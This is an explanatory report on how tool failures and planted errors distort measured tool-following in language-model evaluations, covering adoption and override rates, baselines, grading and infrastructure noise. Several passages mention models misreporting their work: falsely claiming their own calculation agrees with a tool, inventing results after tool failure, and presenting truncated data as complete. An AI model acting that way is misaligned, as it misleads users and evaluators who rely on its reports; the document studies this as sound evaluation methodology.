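# Tool errors in language model evaluations and how they distort measured tool-following

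## How tools enter a model's answer, and where errors get in

Tool-following is the extent to which a language model's final answer goes along with what an external tool returned. A language model can only generate text, so it cannot look up today's share price or run code on its own. Developers therefore connect models to tools such as search engines, calculators and code executors. Evaluators want to know how often a model goes along with its tools, especially when a tool is wrong. They run the model many times on tasks with tools available and count how often it does. This count can be wrong for reasons that have little to do with the model.

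### The tool-call loop

Software outside the model runs every tool. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a Claude model emits a structured request, other software carries out the operation, and the result returns to the conversation. OpenAI's *Function calling* divides the process into five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its inputs. The application runs the tool's code, then sends the model a second request with the output. The model then gives its final response or makes more calls, which repeat the cycle.

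That second request contains the tool definitions, the original prompt, the model's call and the tool's output, which together form the model's context. The tool return, meaning whatever the tool sends back, may be a value, a longer text, an error message or nothing at all, and it reaches the model as more text in the context. According to Anthropic, the model receives only the tool's description and the result, so it can't see how the tool works inside. If a calculator returns a wrong number, the model can detect the error only by comparing that number with something else, such as its own working.

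*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) traces the loop to ReAct, a 2023 method that alternates reasoning, action and observation. The paper describes ReAct as still the dominant design for agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in several steps.

In an evaluation, the harness is the software that runs the model, passes its calls to the tools, stores the logs and sends the results to the grader. The grader labels each answer and can be a fixed rule, a person or another language model. A trial is one run of one model on one task under one condition. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* has separate names for the software that lets a model act and the software that runs the test and adds up the scores, but "harness" can cover both.

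Sometimes the model's provider runs the tool instead of the harness. Anthropic, for example, offers web search and code execution that run on its own servers, and several searches may run before the evaluator receives a response. The evaluator can then read what ran and what it returned, but ordinarily cannot inspect or replace a result before it reaches the model.

### One trial in the log

In an invented trial, the question is "What is 17 × 24?" The correct product is 408, but a faulty calculator returns 418, and the model answers 418.

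The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is an open-source evaluation framework that can serve as the harness. The table lists what such a harness would store, using the event types in *inspect_ai.event*, a reference page for Inspect's logs.

| Step | What happens | What the log holds |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The harness sends the question and the list of tools | First model event, input: the question and one available tool, a calculator |
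| Call | The model writes a request for the calculator | First model event, output: the tool's name and the arguments 17 and 24 |
| Execution | The harness runs the calculator | Tool event: arguments 17 and 24, result 418, error field empty |
| Return | The harness adds the result to the context and queries the model again | Second model event, input: the question, the call and 418 |
| Answer | The model writes its final answer | Second model event, output: 418 |
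| Grading | The grader compares the answer with the target | Score event: target 408, answer 418, label "incorrect" |

The tool event's error field is empty because the calculator did not crash. The correct product appears only in the score event, as the target. Someone who reads only the score event learns that the model got a multiplication wrong. To find out why, they have to compare the score event with the tool event and redo the multiplication.

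The return recorded in the tool event can also differ from the one in the input of the second model event. Inspect cuts very long returns and logs how much it cut, and a custom harness may intercept an error message before it reaches the model. Only what reached the model's context can have influenced the answer, so a trial counts as exposed if the erroneous return appears in the input of the second model event. Here that input contains 418, so the trial is exposed.

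### Loud, silent and planted errors

A loud error produces a visible sign, such as an error message or a timeout notice. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* shows how an application can flag a tool's result as an error and include a message that a weather service is unavailable. The UK AI Security Institute's *Custom Tools* explains that Inspect by default reports a timeout or a missing permission to the model, which can then try something else. An unexpected failure, such as a lost connection to a remote service, instead ends the trial with an error, and there may be no final answer to grade.

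The 418 is a silent error, a wrong return that looks like a normal one. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses "silent" for tool failures that come without any explicit signal. It traces wrong outputs to the tool's input, the surrounding information, or the tool itself. Identifying the source matters for assigning blame. If the model had asked for 17 × 34, a working calculator would have correctly returned 578, and the mistake would lie in the call.

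Sun and colleagues also separate harmful deviations from harmless ones. They treat an error as critical when the distance *d*(*o*, *o*\*) between the tool's output *o* and the correct output *o*\* exceeds a threshold *ε*, beyond which the final result gets worse. If the question were "Is 17 × 24 more than 400?" and the calculator returned 418 instead of 408, the correct answer would still be "yes". That answer would also not show whether the model relied on the calculator.

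Experimenters can also insert a wrong return on purpose, which is called a planted error. For example, the harness might replace a correct 408 with 418 before the result enters the context. The model receives the same text whether the 418 is planted or accidental, but when it is planted, the experimenter has a list of which trials were supposed to carry a wrong value and what that value was.

With these terms in place, the quantity itself is a simple fraction:

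tool-following rate = eligible trials in which the final answer goes along with the tool return ÷ all eligible trials

The tool-following rate depends on which trials count as eligible. Suppose a working calculator returns 408 in each of 100 trials and the model answers 408 every time. The rate is 100%, but a model that ignored the calculator and multiplied correctly would get the same score. Evaluators can restrict the count to trials in which the tool returned a wrong result, which gives the adoption rate. Restricting it further to items that the model answers correctly without the tool gives the override rate.

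### Three entry points for error

The tool may fail unintentionally. Suppose the evaluator assumes the calculator is correct and counts the model as following it whenever the model's answer equals the correct product. If the calculator returns 418 when the product is 408, and the model copies 418, the grader records that the model did not follow the tool. In this case, the unnoticed error makes the model look less inclined to follow tools than it is.

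An accidental tool failure can also distort an experiment with planted errors. For example, an experimenter may plan to insert a wrong value, 418, but the calculator times out first and the model works out 408 unaided. If the experimenter counts this as a trial in which the model resisted a wrong value, it contaminates the sample, because the model never received the wrong value.

Responses and whole trials can also go missing. For example, the model may receive 418, start a long multiplication to check it, and hit the limit on how much text it may process. The UK AI Security Institute's *Setting Limits* notes that Inspect still scores trials that hit a limit, nearly always as "incorrect". An analyst who counts every incorrect answer after a wrong tool return as following the tool will therefore count the interrupted check as a copied 418.

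Other trials drop out of the score. The UK AI Security Institute's *Handling Errors* describes a setting that lets an evaluation continue past failed trials, which by default receive no score. A crash can also leave finished trials out of the log if the harness had not yet written them to disk, though evaluators can often recover them from a separate store that Inspect keeps. Checking a tool's output usually takes more text than copying it, so limits and timeouts will tend to remove trials in which the model checks. This makes the model look more inclined to follow tools than it is. If the model copies 418 in five trials out of ten and checks it in the other five, losing three of the trials with checks raises the measured rate of copying from 50% to 71%.

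Retries can distort the sample too. The same guidance warns that when a fault affects only certain inputs, retrying gives those inputs extra chances of success. The choice of problems can also distort the sample before the first run. An evaluator who picks only multiplications far beyond the model's unaided ability will see a high rate of tool-following, since the model has little basis for questioning the tool's result.

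An answer can be mislabeled even when the sample is sound. Suppose the model writes that the calculator gives 418 but the product is 408. Inspect has a scorer that passes any answer containing the target text. An evaluator who set the target to 418 would record this correction as a case of following. Or suppose the calculator correctly returned 408 but the model wrote 418 by mistake. A grader who knew the calculator had been faulty that week might blame the tool. Either result would be a tool-error answer, meaning an answer recorded, correctly or not, as the product of an erroneous return. Both mistakes make the model look more inclined to follow tools than it is.

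A grader that is too strict about form undercounts tool-following instead. It might not match "four hundred and eighteen" to the calculator's 418, and so miss a case where the model followed the tool. Anthropic describes a grader that penalised "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", and a similar rule would miss a model that copied the tool's result and rounded it.

Some of these errors raise the measured rate of tool-following and others lower it, so they can partly cancel. The rate can therefore look plausible even when it is based on bad trials, and the size of the distortion has to be calculated.

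### What readers take the figure to show

People often interpret a high rate as overtrust, the word Sun and colleagues use for models that copy a wrong output when they could ignore the tool and use their own answer. On that interpretation, the 418 in the example shows that the model failed to check something it could have checked.

The same behaviour can also be seen as good judgement. If a calculator errs once in a thousand multiplications and the model, working alone, errs once in twenty, following the calculator is a sensible general policy, even though it will occasionally produce a wrong answer such as 418. A low rate of tool-following can also be seen as good judgement if the model rejected wrong outputs, but it is a defect if the model rejected correct ones.

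Some readers will take the figure as evidence about honesty. If the model works out 408, reports 418 and claims that the two agree, its account of its own work is false. Readers cannot distinguish this from plain copying by looking only at the final answer. A faulty log can also make a truthful report look dishonest. If the log is missing the calculator's output, a true statement that the calculator gave 418 will look made up.

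These readings need different remedies. A developer who sees overtrust may train the model to question its tools more often. But if the apparent overtrust came from a grader that counted corrections as copies, that training could teach the model to reject correct tool returns.

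## Deciding what counts as following a tool

Before running any trials, the evaluator has to decide what qualifies as following a tool and which trials to count.

### Calling a tool and using its return

A model may call a calculator and ignore the result, or it may never call the calculator. Its final answer won't reflect the calculator's output in either case, but a model that made no call had no output to follow. Evaluators therefore need to measure separately how often a model calls the tool and how often it follows the output when it does.

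*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measured the two separately on 1,000 tasks from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool, and the simulated tool returns a value that differs from the one the model probably learned in training. The other 250 are control tasks, such as explaining dollar-cost averaging, which offer the same tools but don't require them. If the model calls a tool, the harness supplies the result and blocks further calls while the model writes its answer.

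Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B are similar in size, but they scored 8.91% and 98.00% on the control tasks. A model fails a control task if it calls any tool, even if its answer is right. Llama called a tool on 77.73% of these tasks and Qwen on none, which accounts for about 78 of the 89 percentage points between their scores. Llama also gave more wrong answers without calling a tool, which accounts for the other 11.

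The two models were much closer on the tasks that needed a tool. Llama called the expected tool and faithfully reported its return on 62.58% of them, and Qwen did so on 79.00%. Excluding the tasks on which the model skipped the tool raises the figures to about 83% and 97%, a gap of 14 points. Using the call rate to measure tool-following would rank Llama above Qwen, although Llama was less likely to report the returns it received faithfully.

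Control tasks aren't enough on their own either, because a model that never calls a tool gets a perfect score on items that need no call, as *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) points out. A call also doesn't show that the model needed help. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) compared models' perceived need for a tool with the actual benefit of calling one, and found a mismatch in every model it tested.

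Call rates also shift with the wording of the prompt. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B switched between calling and not calling the tool on 85% of graph items when the wording changed. Mistral-Small-24B switched on 38% of them, yet its overall call rate moved by only 6 points because switches in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

The harness also affects measured tool-following. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-14B issued tool calls in 61% of trials in one harness and in 93.5% through a built-in function-calling interface. In the first harness, proprietary models often wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same output. The software accepted the answer and ended the trial before the tool ran, so the answer stated the result the model had predicted. If that prediction is correct, an evaluator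 who reads only final answers will credit the model with following a tool that never ran.

The evaluator also has to decide whether the model should follow the tool. In a finance prompt, Soni tells the model that "the tool return is ground truth" and that it must report the return even when it contradicts the model's own memory. A model that does so passes, but the same behaviour counts as a failure in an experiment with planted errors.

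### When following can be observed

Suppose again that the question is 17 × 24, and we test the model once without the calculator. The table shows what we can infer from the final answer in each case.

| | Model's unaided answer is right (408) | Model's unaided answer is wrong (398) |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool is right (408)** | No conflict. A final 408 could come from the tool or from the model | Conflict. A final 408 suggests that the model accepted a correct return |
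| **Tool is wrong (418)** | Conflict. A final 418 suggests that a wrong return displaced a right answer | Conflict. A final 418 suggests that the model exchanged one wrong answer for another |

If the unaided answer in the last cell were also 418, it would no longer conflict with the tool's output, and the final answer would again not show whether the model followed the tool.

Researchers who study how people use AI advice ran into the same problem earlier. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) separately reports how often people agree with the advice and how often they adopt it after first disagreeing. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance cannot be inferred when a person's first decision matches the advice. But the field has no settled convention. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) compares scoring schemes, and a case where the person and the AI were both right from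 the start counts as appropriate reliance under one scheme and as not applicable under another.

Counting every agreement between the model and the calculator as tool-following inflates the measured rate, even when both make mistakes. Suppose a model that ignores its calculator multiplies correctly 80% of the time, and the calculator is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be right in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of trials, so the measured rate will be at least 72%.

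Plain agreement with a tool is more informative if the evaluator also knows how often the model would have answered differently without it. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave a language model a tool, a graph neural network that predicted the subject category of papers in a citation network. The final answers of a 7-billion-parameter model matched the tool's prediction in 97.6–99.2% of trials, but matched the model's tool-free answers in only 17–37%. In at least 60% of trials, therefore, the tool and the unaided model disagreed and the final answer matched the tool.

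Low agreement also needs careful interpretation. The smallest model in that experiment agreed with the tool in at most 10% of trials, but it averaged only 0.3 tool calls per query, and the harness recorded a default category whenever the model gave no readable answer. Wang and Vemuri attribute the low agreement to inability to use the tool rather than scepticism.

To find the conflicts, the evaluator needs an answer that the tool did not influence. For this reason, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes access to a person's own prior prediction. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), participants answer a question, see a language model's advice and then answer again. When the subject is a language model, the evaluator can ask the question in a separate run without the tool, which keeps the first answer out of the context of the second. The drawback is that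 the model might have given a different unaided answer on another run.

Evaluators also need conflicts in which the tool is right. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) point out in *ClashEval* that a test with only wrong documents would give top marks to a model that always ignores documents. They tested six models of the time on questions accompanied by a document that was sometimes wrong. When only the document was right, Claude Opus gave the document's answer in 90.1% of cases and GPT-4o in 90.3%. When only the model's own answer was right, Opus switched to the document's wrong answer in 31.3% of cases and GPT-4o in 60.8%.

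*To Rely or Not to Rely?* combines the two kinds of conflict by dividing the rate of following correct advice by the rate of following wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means the person follows correct and wrong advice equally often. Calculated from Wu and colleagues' figures, the ratio is about 2.9 for Opus and 1.5 for GPT-4o.

### What adoption and override can show

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, planted errors in the returns of a web search, a code executor and a sub-agent, which is a second language model that handles part of a task. They report both the adoption rate and the override rate, which as formulas are:

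adoption rate = exposed trials in which the final answer gives the planted value ÷ all exposed trials

override rate = exposed trials on known items in which the final answer gives the planted value ÷ all exposed trials on known items

A "known item" here is one that the model answers correctly without the tool, by whatever test the evaluator sets.

The adoption rate measures how often a wrong return reaches the user. That matters to anyone deploying the model, but it doesn't establish overtrust, as Yang and colleagues note, because tools exist to provide information and computation that the model lacks.

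In an invented example, two models each receive 100 wrong tool returns on different sets of items. Both adopt 25% of the wrong returns on items they know (their override rate) and 90% on items they don't. The first model knows 60 of its items, so it adopts 15 + 36 = 51 wrong returns. The second knows 20, so it adopts 5 + 72 = 77. Their override rates are the same, and their adoption rates of 51% and 77% differ only because the first model knows more of its items.

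Yang and colleagues' web-search results show a similar pattern. Adoption rose from 59.7% for facts that never change to 76.6% for fast-changing ones, while override changed little, from 53.9% to 56.1%.

A model that frequently follows a tool can still do better than it would without the tool. In Wang and Vemuri's experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 29–71% with the tool, depending on the type of item, and 16–42% without any tool. A perfect selector, which always picked a correct answer if any of the tested methods had produced one, would have scored 12–22 points higher than the model with the tool, but it would have to know the right answer in advance. The selectors that Wang and Vemuri could build from ordinary signs of uncertainty closed at most about a third of that gap, so most of the gap is weak evidence of poor judgment.

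The override rate reflects overtrust more closely because it measures how often a wrong return displaced an answer the model could produce. It leaves out every item whose answer the model doesn't know, including those where the return was absurd enough to reject anyway. For example, Yang and colleagues planted the number 11 as the name of Germany's chancellor.

Both rates depend on the denominator. For web search, Yang and colleagues counted only exposed trials. For the code executor, they counted every scheduled run, including 237 without a readable answer and 26 that ended in a connection or service error, and treated these as cases of not adopting. The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. In a smaller search test with 90 questions, Claude Sonnet 5 received the planted value on 54 questions and adopted it on 32, while Grok 4.6 received it on all 90 and adopted it on 44. Sonnet's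 rate is higher than Grok's among exposed trials (59% to 49%) but lower among all trials (36% to 49%), though neither ordering is secure with so few questions.

A published figure can hide this choice. Wu and colleagues report a "context bias" of 15.7% for Claude Opus, half the 31.3% in their breakdown. The lower figure is consistent with a denominator that also includes an equal number of conflicts where the document was right. A reader who took 15.7% as the override rate would think Opus adopted the document's wrong answer half as often as it did.

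### The no-tool baseline and its traps

The conflict table and the override rate both use a no-tool baseline, in which the model answers the same items without the tool. Any difference between the conditions other than the tool itself can affect the comparison. In Yang and colleagues' search experiment, the two system prompts differ only in the line that describes the tool. In the code experiment, the tool prompt also tells the model to use the tool, so the results partly reflect how well the model obeys that instruction.

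A model may give a planted value even without the tool. For one search condition, Yang and colleagues chose values that had once been correct or were easy to confuse with the right answer, such as Olaf Scholz for the current German chancellor. A model whose training data ends before Scholz left office may name him without searching. Counting that answer as adoption mistakes the model's outdated knowledge for the tool's influence.

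The remedy is to count how often the planted value appears in the no-tool runs on the same items, and subtract:

excess adoption = adoption rate − unaided rate of the planted value

If a model names Scholz in 70% of trials where the tool returns that name and in 20% of unaided trials, the tool's return accounts for 50 of the 70 percentage points. The override rate reduces this problem by requiring mostly correct unaided answers, but a model that says "Scholz" in one of three unaided runs can still meet that requirement. Using an invented name brings the unaided rate close to zero, but an invented name may also be easier to reject. A lower adoption rate for invented names therefore doesn't show how much of the difference from real names is due to plausibility.

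Soni's benchmark has a related uncertainty because its tasks assume that the model is likely to remember a particular value. Soni says "memorized prior" describes how the tasks are designed, not where a model's answer came from. Wu and colleagues instead asked each model the question without the document and recorded its answer.

The test for a known item can mislead too. Yang and colleagues accept an item if at least two of three unaided answers are correct. Suppose the model answers a certain item correctly with probability *p* = 0.6 on each independent run. The item passes with probability

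3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 0.432 + 0.216 = 0.648

A question that the model gets wrong in 40% of fresh runs still passes the test about two times in three, so passing doesn't mean that the model knows the answer. The next table compares this test with some alternatives.

| Chance of a correct unaided answer | Passes 1 of 1 | Passes 2 of 3 | Passes 3 of 3 | Passes at least 9 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
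| 30% | 30% | 21.6% | 2.7% | under 0.1% |
| 60% | 60% | 64.8% | 21.6% | 4.6% |
| 95% | 95% | 99.3% | 85.7% | 91.4% |

The two-of-three rule lets through slightly more of the 60% items than a single run would. If half of the items in a test are 60% items and half are 95% items, 60% items make up about 39% of those that pass. Ten runs separate the groups far better, but take more than three times as much compute.

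Multiple-choice questions make the problem worse, since a model that guesses among four options passes the two-of-three test 15.6% of the time. In one extension, Yang and colleagues used four-choice questions about long documents, and the models averaged 40.3% without the tool. If every question had a 40% chance of a correct answer, 35% of them would pass, and the models would still miss each one in 60% of new runs. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the models may well have known some of the answers. Even so, we can't treat the 91.9% override rate on this task as the share of known answers that wrong reports displaced.

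As a check, the evaluator can run the selected items again without the tool and compare that accuracy with the accuracy under planted errors. If the model gets 80% of the items right in these fresh runs and 45% with the planted errors, the errors lowered its accuracy by 35 percentage points. Reusing the selection runs would make the unaided accuracy look too high, because items on which the model happened to do well were more likely to be selected.

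### Which part of the response to score

Suppose the calculator returns 418, the model's working gives 408, and the model answers "418, although my own calculation gives 408". The final answer follows the tool, the working contradicts it, and the user receives a warning. An evaluator who gives this response a single label loses some of that information.

For web search, Yang and colleagues score the value in the part of the response marked as the final answer. Their grader labels it as the correct value, the planted value, a blend of both, some other value, or no committed answer. Only the planted value counts as adoption. Other values need their own label because a wrong answer doesn't always come from the tool. When only the model's own answer was right in tests by Wu and colleagues, Llama-3 gave the document's wrong answer in 52.9% of cases and neither answer in 26.3%. An evaluator who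 counted every wrong answer as following the document would report a rate of 79.2%.

Evaluations can separately score what the model tells the user about the tool. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) notes that benchmarks based on final-answer correctness give the same score to an invented result and an honest report of a failed tool if neither response contains the right answer. It scores the truthfulness of the report instead. Yang and colleagues likewise checked final answers for warnings about the tool, and found them in only 4.2% of responses that adopted the tool's output. A model can also misstate what the tool returned, which neither an adoption label nor a warning label captures.

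A model's intermediate steps can show whether it noticed a conflict before adopting the planted value. Yang and colleagues found that two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 88–96% of the code-executor runs where they adopted the planted value, and often stated the correct value too. But the label for mentioning a conflict also covers remarks about formatting and rounding, so it doesn't always mean that the model spotted the planted error.

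Access to a model's reasoning varies by provider. The Qwen models returned full reasoning traces, while the GPT and Gemini models returned only summaries, and often none. Gemini-3.1-flash-lite adopted the tool's result in 214 code-executor runs, but only 3 of those had a readable summary, so its 67% rate of mentioning a conflict means two runs out of three. The final answer is available in far more trials, so it is a better basis for the headline rate. Evaluators can then report warnings and conflicts in the reasoning separately, each with the number of responses they could read.

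## Finding the errors that tools make on their own

The adoption and override rates both count trials in which the tool returned something wrong, so the evaluator has to know which returns were wrong. The evaluator has a list of the planted errors, but tools also fail unintentionally. An evaluator who doesn't look for those failures will count them as correct returns or as the model's own mistakes.

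### What each failure looks like

The table lists common failures. Many involve an API (the interface one program uses to send requests to another) or a container (an isolated environment where the harness runs code).

| Failure | What reaches the model | What the log holds | Usual misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | A timeout notice, or nothing if the trial ends first | A long gap after the call, sometimes an error | The model was slow or gave up |
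| Rate limit (a cap on requests) | A refusal, or an empty result if the tool hides the refusal | Errors that bunch together when many trials run at once | The model preferred its memory to the tool |
| Empty result | An empty list or blank text | A successful call with no content | The model ignored the tool or invented an answer |
| Changed interface | An error about an unknown input, or a normal-looking result that ignores the input | An error or a successful call | The model can't write proper calls |
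| Stale data | A value that used to be right | A successful call, often with no date for the data | The model relied on outdated knowledge |
| Killed container | Usually nothing, because the run stops | A trial that breaks off, with the reason in a separate system log | The model failed the task |
| Wrong value from search | A normal-looking value | A successful call | The model got the fact wrong |
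| Wrong value from another model | A fluent report | A successful call, with the other model's steps in a separate log | The main model reasoned badly |

The same fault can be reported or hidden depending on the wrapper, the code that connects the harness to an outside service. Suppose a price service rejects a request because too many trials are running at once. One wrapper reports the error, while another returns an empty list. A model that receives the empty list may answer from memory, and a grader who reads only the answer will conclude that the model ignored its tool.

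Evaluators can't count on the model to point out such faults. The agents tested in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reacted as though something was wrong in 91.3% of trials with an error message, but in only 58.8% of trials with a normal-looking wrong value. Their baseline rate of reporting nonexistent problems was 26.8%, so a complaint from the model is weak evidence that the tool failed.

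### Wrong values that look normal

In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent requests to 15 public research APIs with no model involved. For each API, they tried the documented filter and then two or three plausible wrong names for it. Ten of the 15 ignored at least one wrong name and returned the count for the whole unfiltered collection with a success status code. ChEMBL, a database of bioactive molecules, returned 2,921,148 instead of 4,225, about 691 times the correct count.

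Other mistakes had similar results. Six of the 14 APIs that Dip and colleagues could test for page size sent fewer records than requested without returning an error. Three dropped a filter when its value contained a typo. In total, 11 of the 15 APIs had at least one of these silent faults.

A model that uses a wrong filter name from documentation the evaluator supplied has followed its instructions, but the evaluator might blame it because the mistake appears in its request. The same can happen when a service renames a filter, since requests with the old name may still return plausible numbers.

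Data can also go missing on the way to the model. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) audited 15 biological research tools and confirmed 91 silent failures, including 52 in the services' APIs and 25 in the wrappers. In one case, an API capped the number of records and the agent presented the partial list as complete. The agent generally told the user about loud failures, such as an unavailable service, but often didn't mention possible truncation. Singh and colleagues tested failures they already suspected from documentation and bug reports, so their count shows where silent errors arise but not how often they occur.

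Stale data can also mislead the grader. Suppose a search tool returns the name of a company's former chief executive, and the answer key is equally out of date. A model that follows the tool is marked correct, while a model that names the current chief executive is marked wrong.

When the tool is a language model, like the sub-agent in Yang and colleagues' experiment, the same request may return a different value on a second run. An evaluator who reads only the main model's log sees a successful call followed by a wrong answer. They also need the tool's log to find where the error began.

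### Commands that stalled for two minutes

A failure can also be missing from the harness's log. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) tested how well agents repair 112 historical security bugs from open-source projects. In runs with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, many cases took far longer than expected. An agent might issue tens of commands and lose tens of minutes to delays, although each command took well under a second when the researchers ran it by hand in the same container.

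The cause was a hidden safety check that Claude Code ran with a second, smaller model before each command. The researchers sent all model requests through a proxy, a program that forwards them to the right provider, but they hadn't configured it to forward requests to that second model. Each check therefore hung for about 120 seconds, after which Claude Code allowed the command anyway.

Neither the agent's transcript nor the harness's logs recorded the check. Le and colleagues found it by comparing running times with the proxy's request log, and fixed the problem with a little-known setting that redirected the check to a model the proxy could reach. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* attributes the stall to Claude Code's background check, but the stall also required the missing route in the researchers' own proxy.

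The delay affects some runs more than others. With a 30-minute limit per task, two minutes per command leaves room for about 15 commands, which may be enough to copy a tool's result but not to check it. Le and colleagues note that the stall especially penalises large projects, which require more searching and testing. They add that an operator who doesn't monitor the raw model traffic will read the failures as a lack of ability. It is unclear how many patches were lost to the stall. Le and colleagues recommend invalidating a run when this happens instead of scoring it as a failure.

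### Containers killed by their own limits

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured the effects of giving a harness too few computing resources. Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in pods, the units in which Anthropic's cluster runs containers. Most of these errors were unrelated to the model's ability to solve the task.

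The software that runs containers has two memory settings. It reserves the guaranteed allocation for the container in advance, and it kills the container if memory use reaches the hard limit. Anthropic's cluster used the benchmark's recommended value for both. Suppose that value is 4 GB and a task normally needs 3 GB, but briefly needs 4.2 GB while installing a package. The software kills the container during the installation, even if the machine has memory to spare. With a 12 GB limit, the container would have survived. The official leaderboard used a system that tolerated such spikes.

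Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The table shows the three settings for which Anthropic reports the main figures.

| Hard limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the tightest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the recommended value | 5.8% | (baseline) |
| Three times the recommended value | 2.1% | No detectable change (*p* = 0.40) |
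| None | 0.5% | 6 percentage points higher (*p* < 0.01) |

Raising the limit to three times the recommended value removed almost two-thirds of the infrastructure errors without a detectable effect on success. Most of the crashed runs would not have reached a correct solution anyway. An evaluator therefore can't correct a score by assuming that crashed runs would have succeeded, or even that they would have succeeded as often as the other runs.

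Beyond the threefold limit, the test became easier. Infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4, so runs that no longer hit those errors can't explain the whole gain. Extra memory also allowed the agent to use approaches that the tighter limits ruled out. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages, which exhausts the memory under tight limits before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory, so the limit determines which approach succeeds.

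Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed allocation and the hard limit separately, far enough apart to absorb spikes in usage but close enough that scores at the two settings differ only by noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a hard limit of three times the recommended value met that condition. Other benchmarks will need their own multiplier. On SWE-bench, where agents fix problems in real software projects, five times the baseline memory raised scores by only 1.54 points across 227 problems, each run 10 times.

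The study measured task success, so its 6-point gap doesn't estimate the error in a tool-following rate. Tight memory limits could still distort that rate in the same way as limits on text and time, because checking a result often takes more memory than copying it. Whether to exclude the killed runs is a separate decision about the sample.

### Why tool errors go with failed tasks

Even when the log records every error, it can be hard to tell what effect the errors had. In *The Tool Decathlon*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks across 32 applications such as email, calendars and databases. They recorded two kinds of tool-call error: calls to tools that don't exist, and errors raised while a tool was running. The harness passed the errors back to the model so that it could try again.

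For most models, runs with tool-call errors succeeded less often than runs without them, and the gap was widest for GPT-5. Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that misunderstanding a tool hurts performance. Across models, however, they found no significant correlation between success rate and the frequency of execution errors. They suggest that error messages may even help a model learn how a tool works.

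Task difficulty could produce the gap within each model. Imagine that each call has a 3% chance of an error and that errors have no effect on success. Half of the runs are on easy tasks, which take 10 calls and succeed 60% of the time, and half are on hard tasks, which take 40 calls and succeed 20% of the time. The chance of at least one error is

easy task: 1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%

hard task: 1 − 0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 70%

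Most runs with an error are therefore on hard tasks. Runs with an error succeed about 31% of the time, compared with 49% for runs without one, even though the errors did not affect the outcomes.

Comparing runs on the same task removes much of this problem. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 runs of coding agents and found at least one hallucinated tool call, meaning a call based on something that wasn't there, in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones. The pattern also held among issues that had both failed and successful runs. But the failures could still be causing the bad calls, because an agent that is already failing may make more of them before it stops.

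These correlations also mix the tool's faults with the model's. An execution error in Toolathlon may occur because the model gave a wrong input or requested a file that doesn't exist, and silent errors aren't counted. To learn how tool failures affect the outcome, an experimenter has to cause them at randomly chosen points.

### From unstable services to controlled ones

In an early experiment of this kind, *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) disabled a random share of working tools, up to half of them, and success fell substantially. Because the tools were chosen at random, the result shows that outages lower success, but it provides little evidence about the effects of wrong values.

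Guo and colleagues ran the experiment because a popular benchmark, ToolBench, had become unstable. It relied on a large collection of public online APIs, and when they tested these, only 44.4% of calls succeeded. Some of the failures may have come from the calls themselves, which a language model wrote. They also repeated four of the published tests, and all four scores had dropped. A difference between a new model's score and an old one could therefore have come partly from changes in the APIs.

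The replacement in *StableToolBench* first looked for a stored response to the same request, then tried the real API, and if that failed, asked GPT-4 Turbo to simulate a response. This kept the benchmark running, but it could also hide errors, because the model being tested received a plausible made-up response where the real service would have returned an error. The successor, *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025), trained a model to imitate more than 7,000 APIs.

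Some current benchmarks still use live services, but under more controlled conditions. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) uses 36 tool servers built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. It fixes the server versions and restarts the servers between runs, but deliberately leaves rate limits and temporary errors in place. Fixing a server's version doesn't prevent changes in the outside service behind it. During the evaluation for *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), one hosted service changed its list of tools. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for assuming that such servers don't change.

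Facts change, as interfaces do, so Li and colleagues' grader fetches the correct answer again at grading time for tasks about current information, such as train schedules.

Other benchmarks replace the live service. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) builds tasks from real interactions with live servers and then scores models under deterministic replay, so that changes in the service don't alter the test. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) points out that a fixed store of responses misses failures that depend on earlier actions, such as a payment refused for lack of funds. That project instead runs its own servers and resets them to the same starting point before each run.

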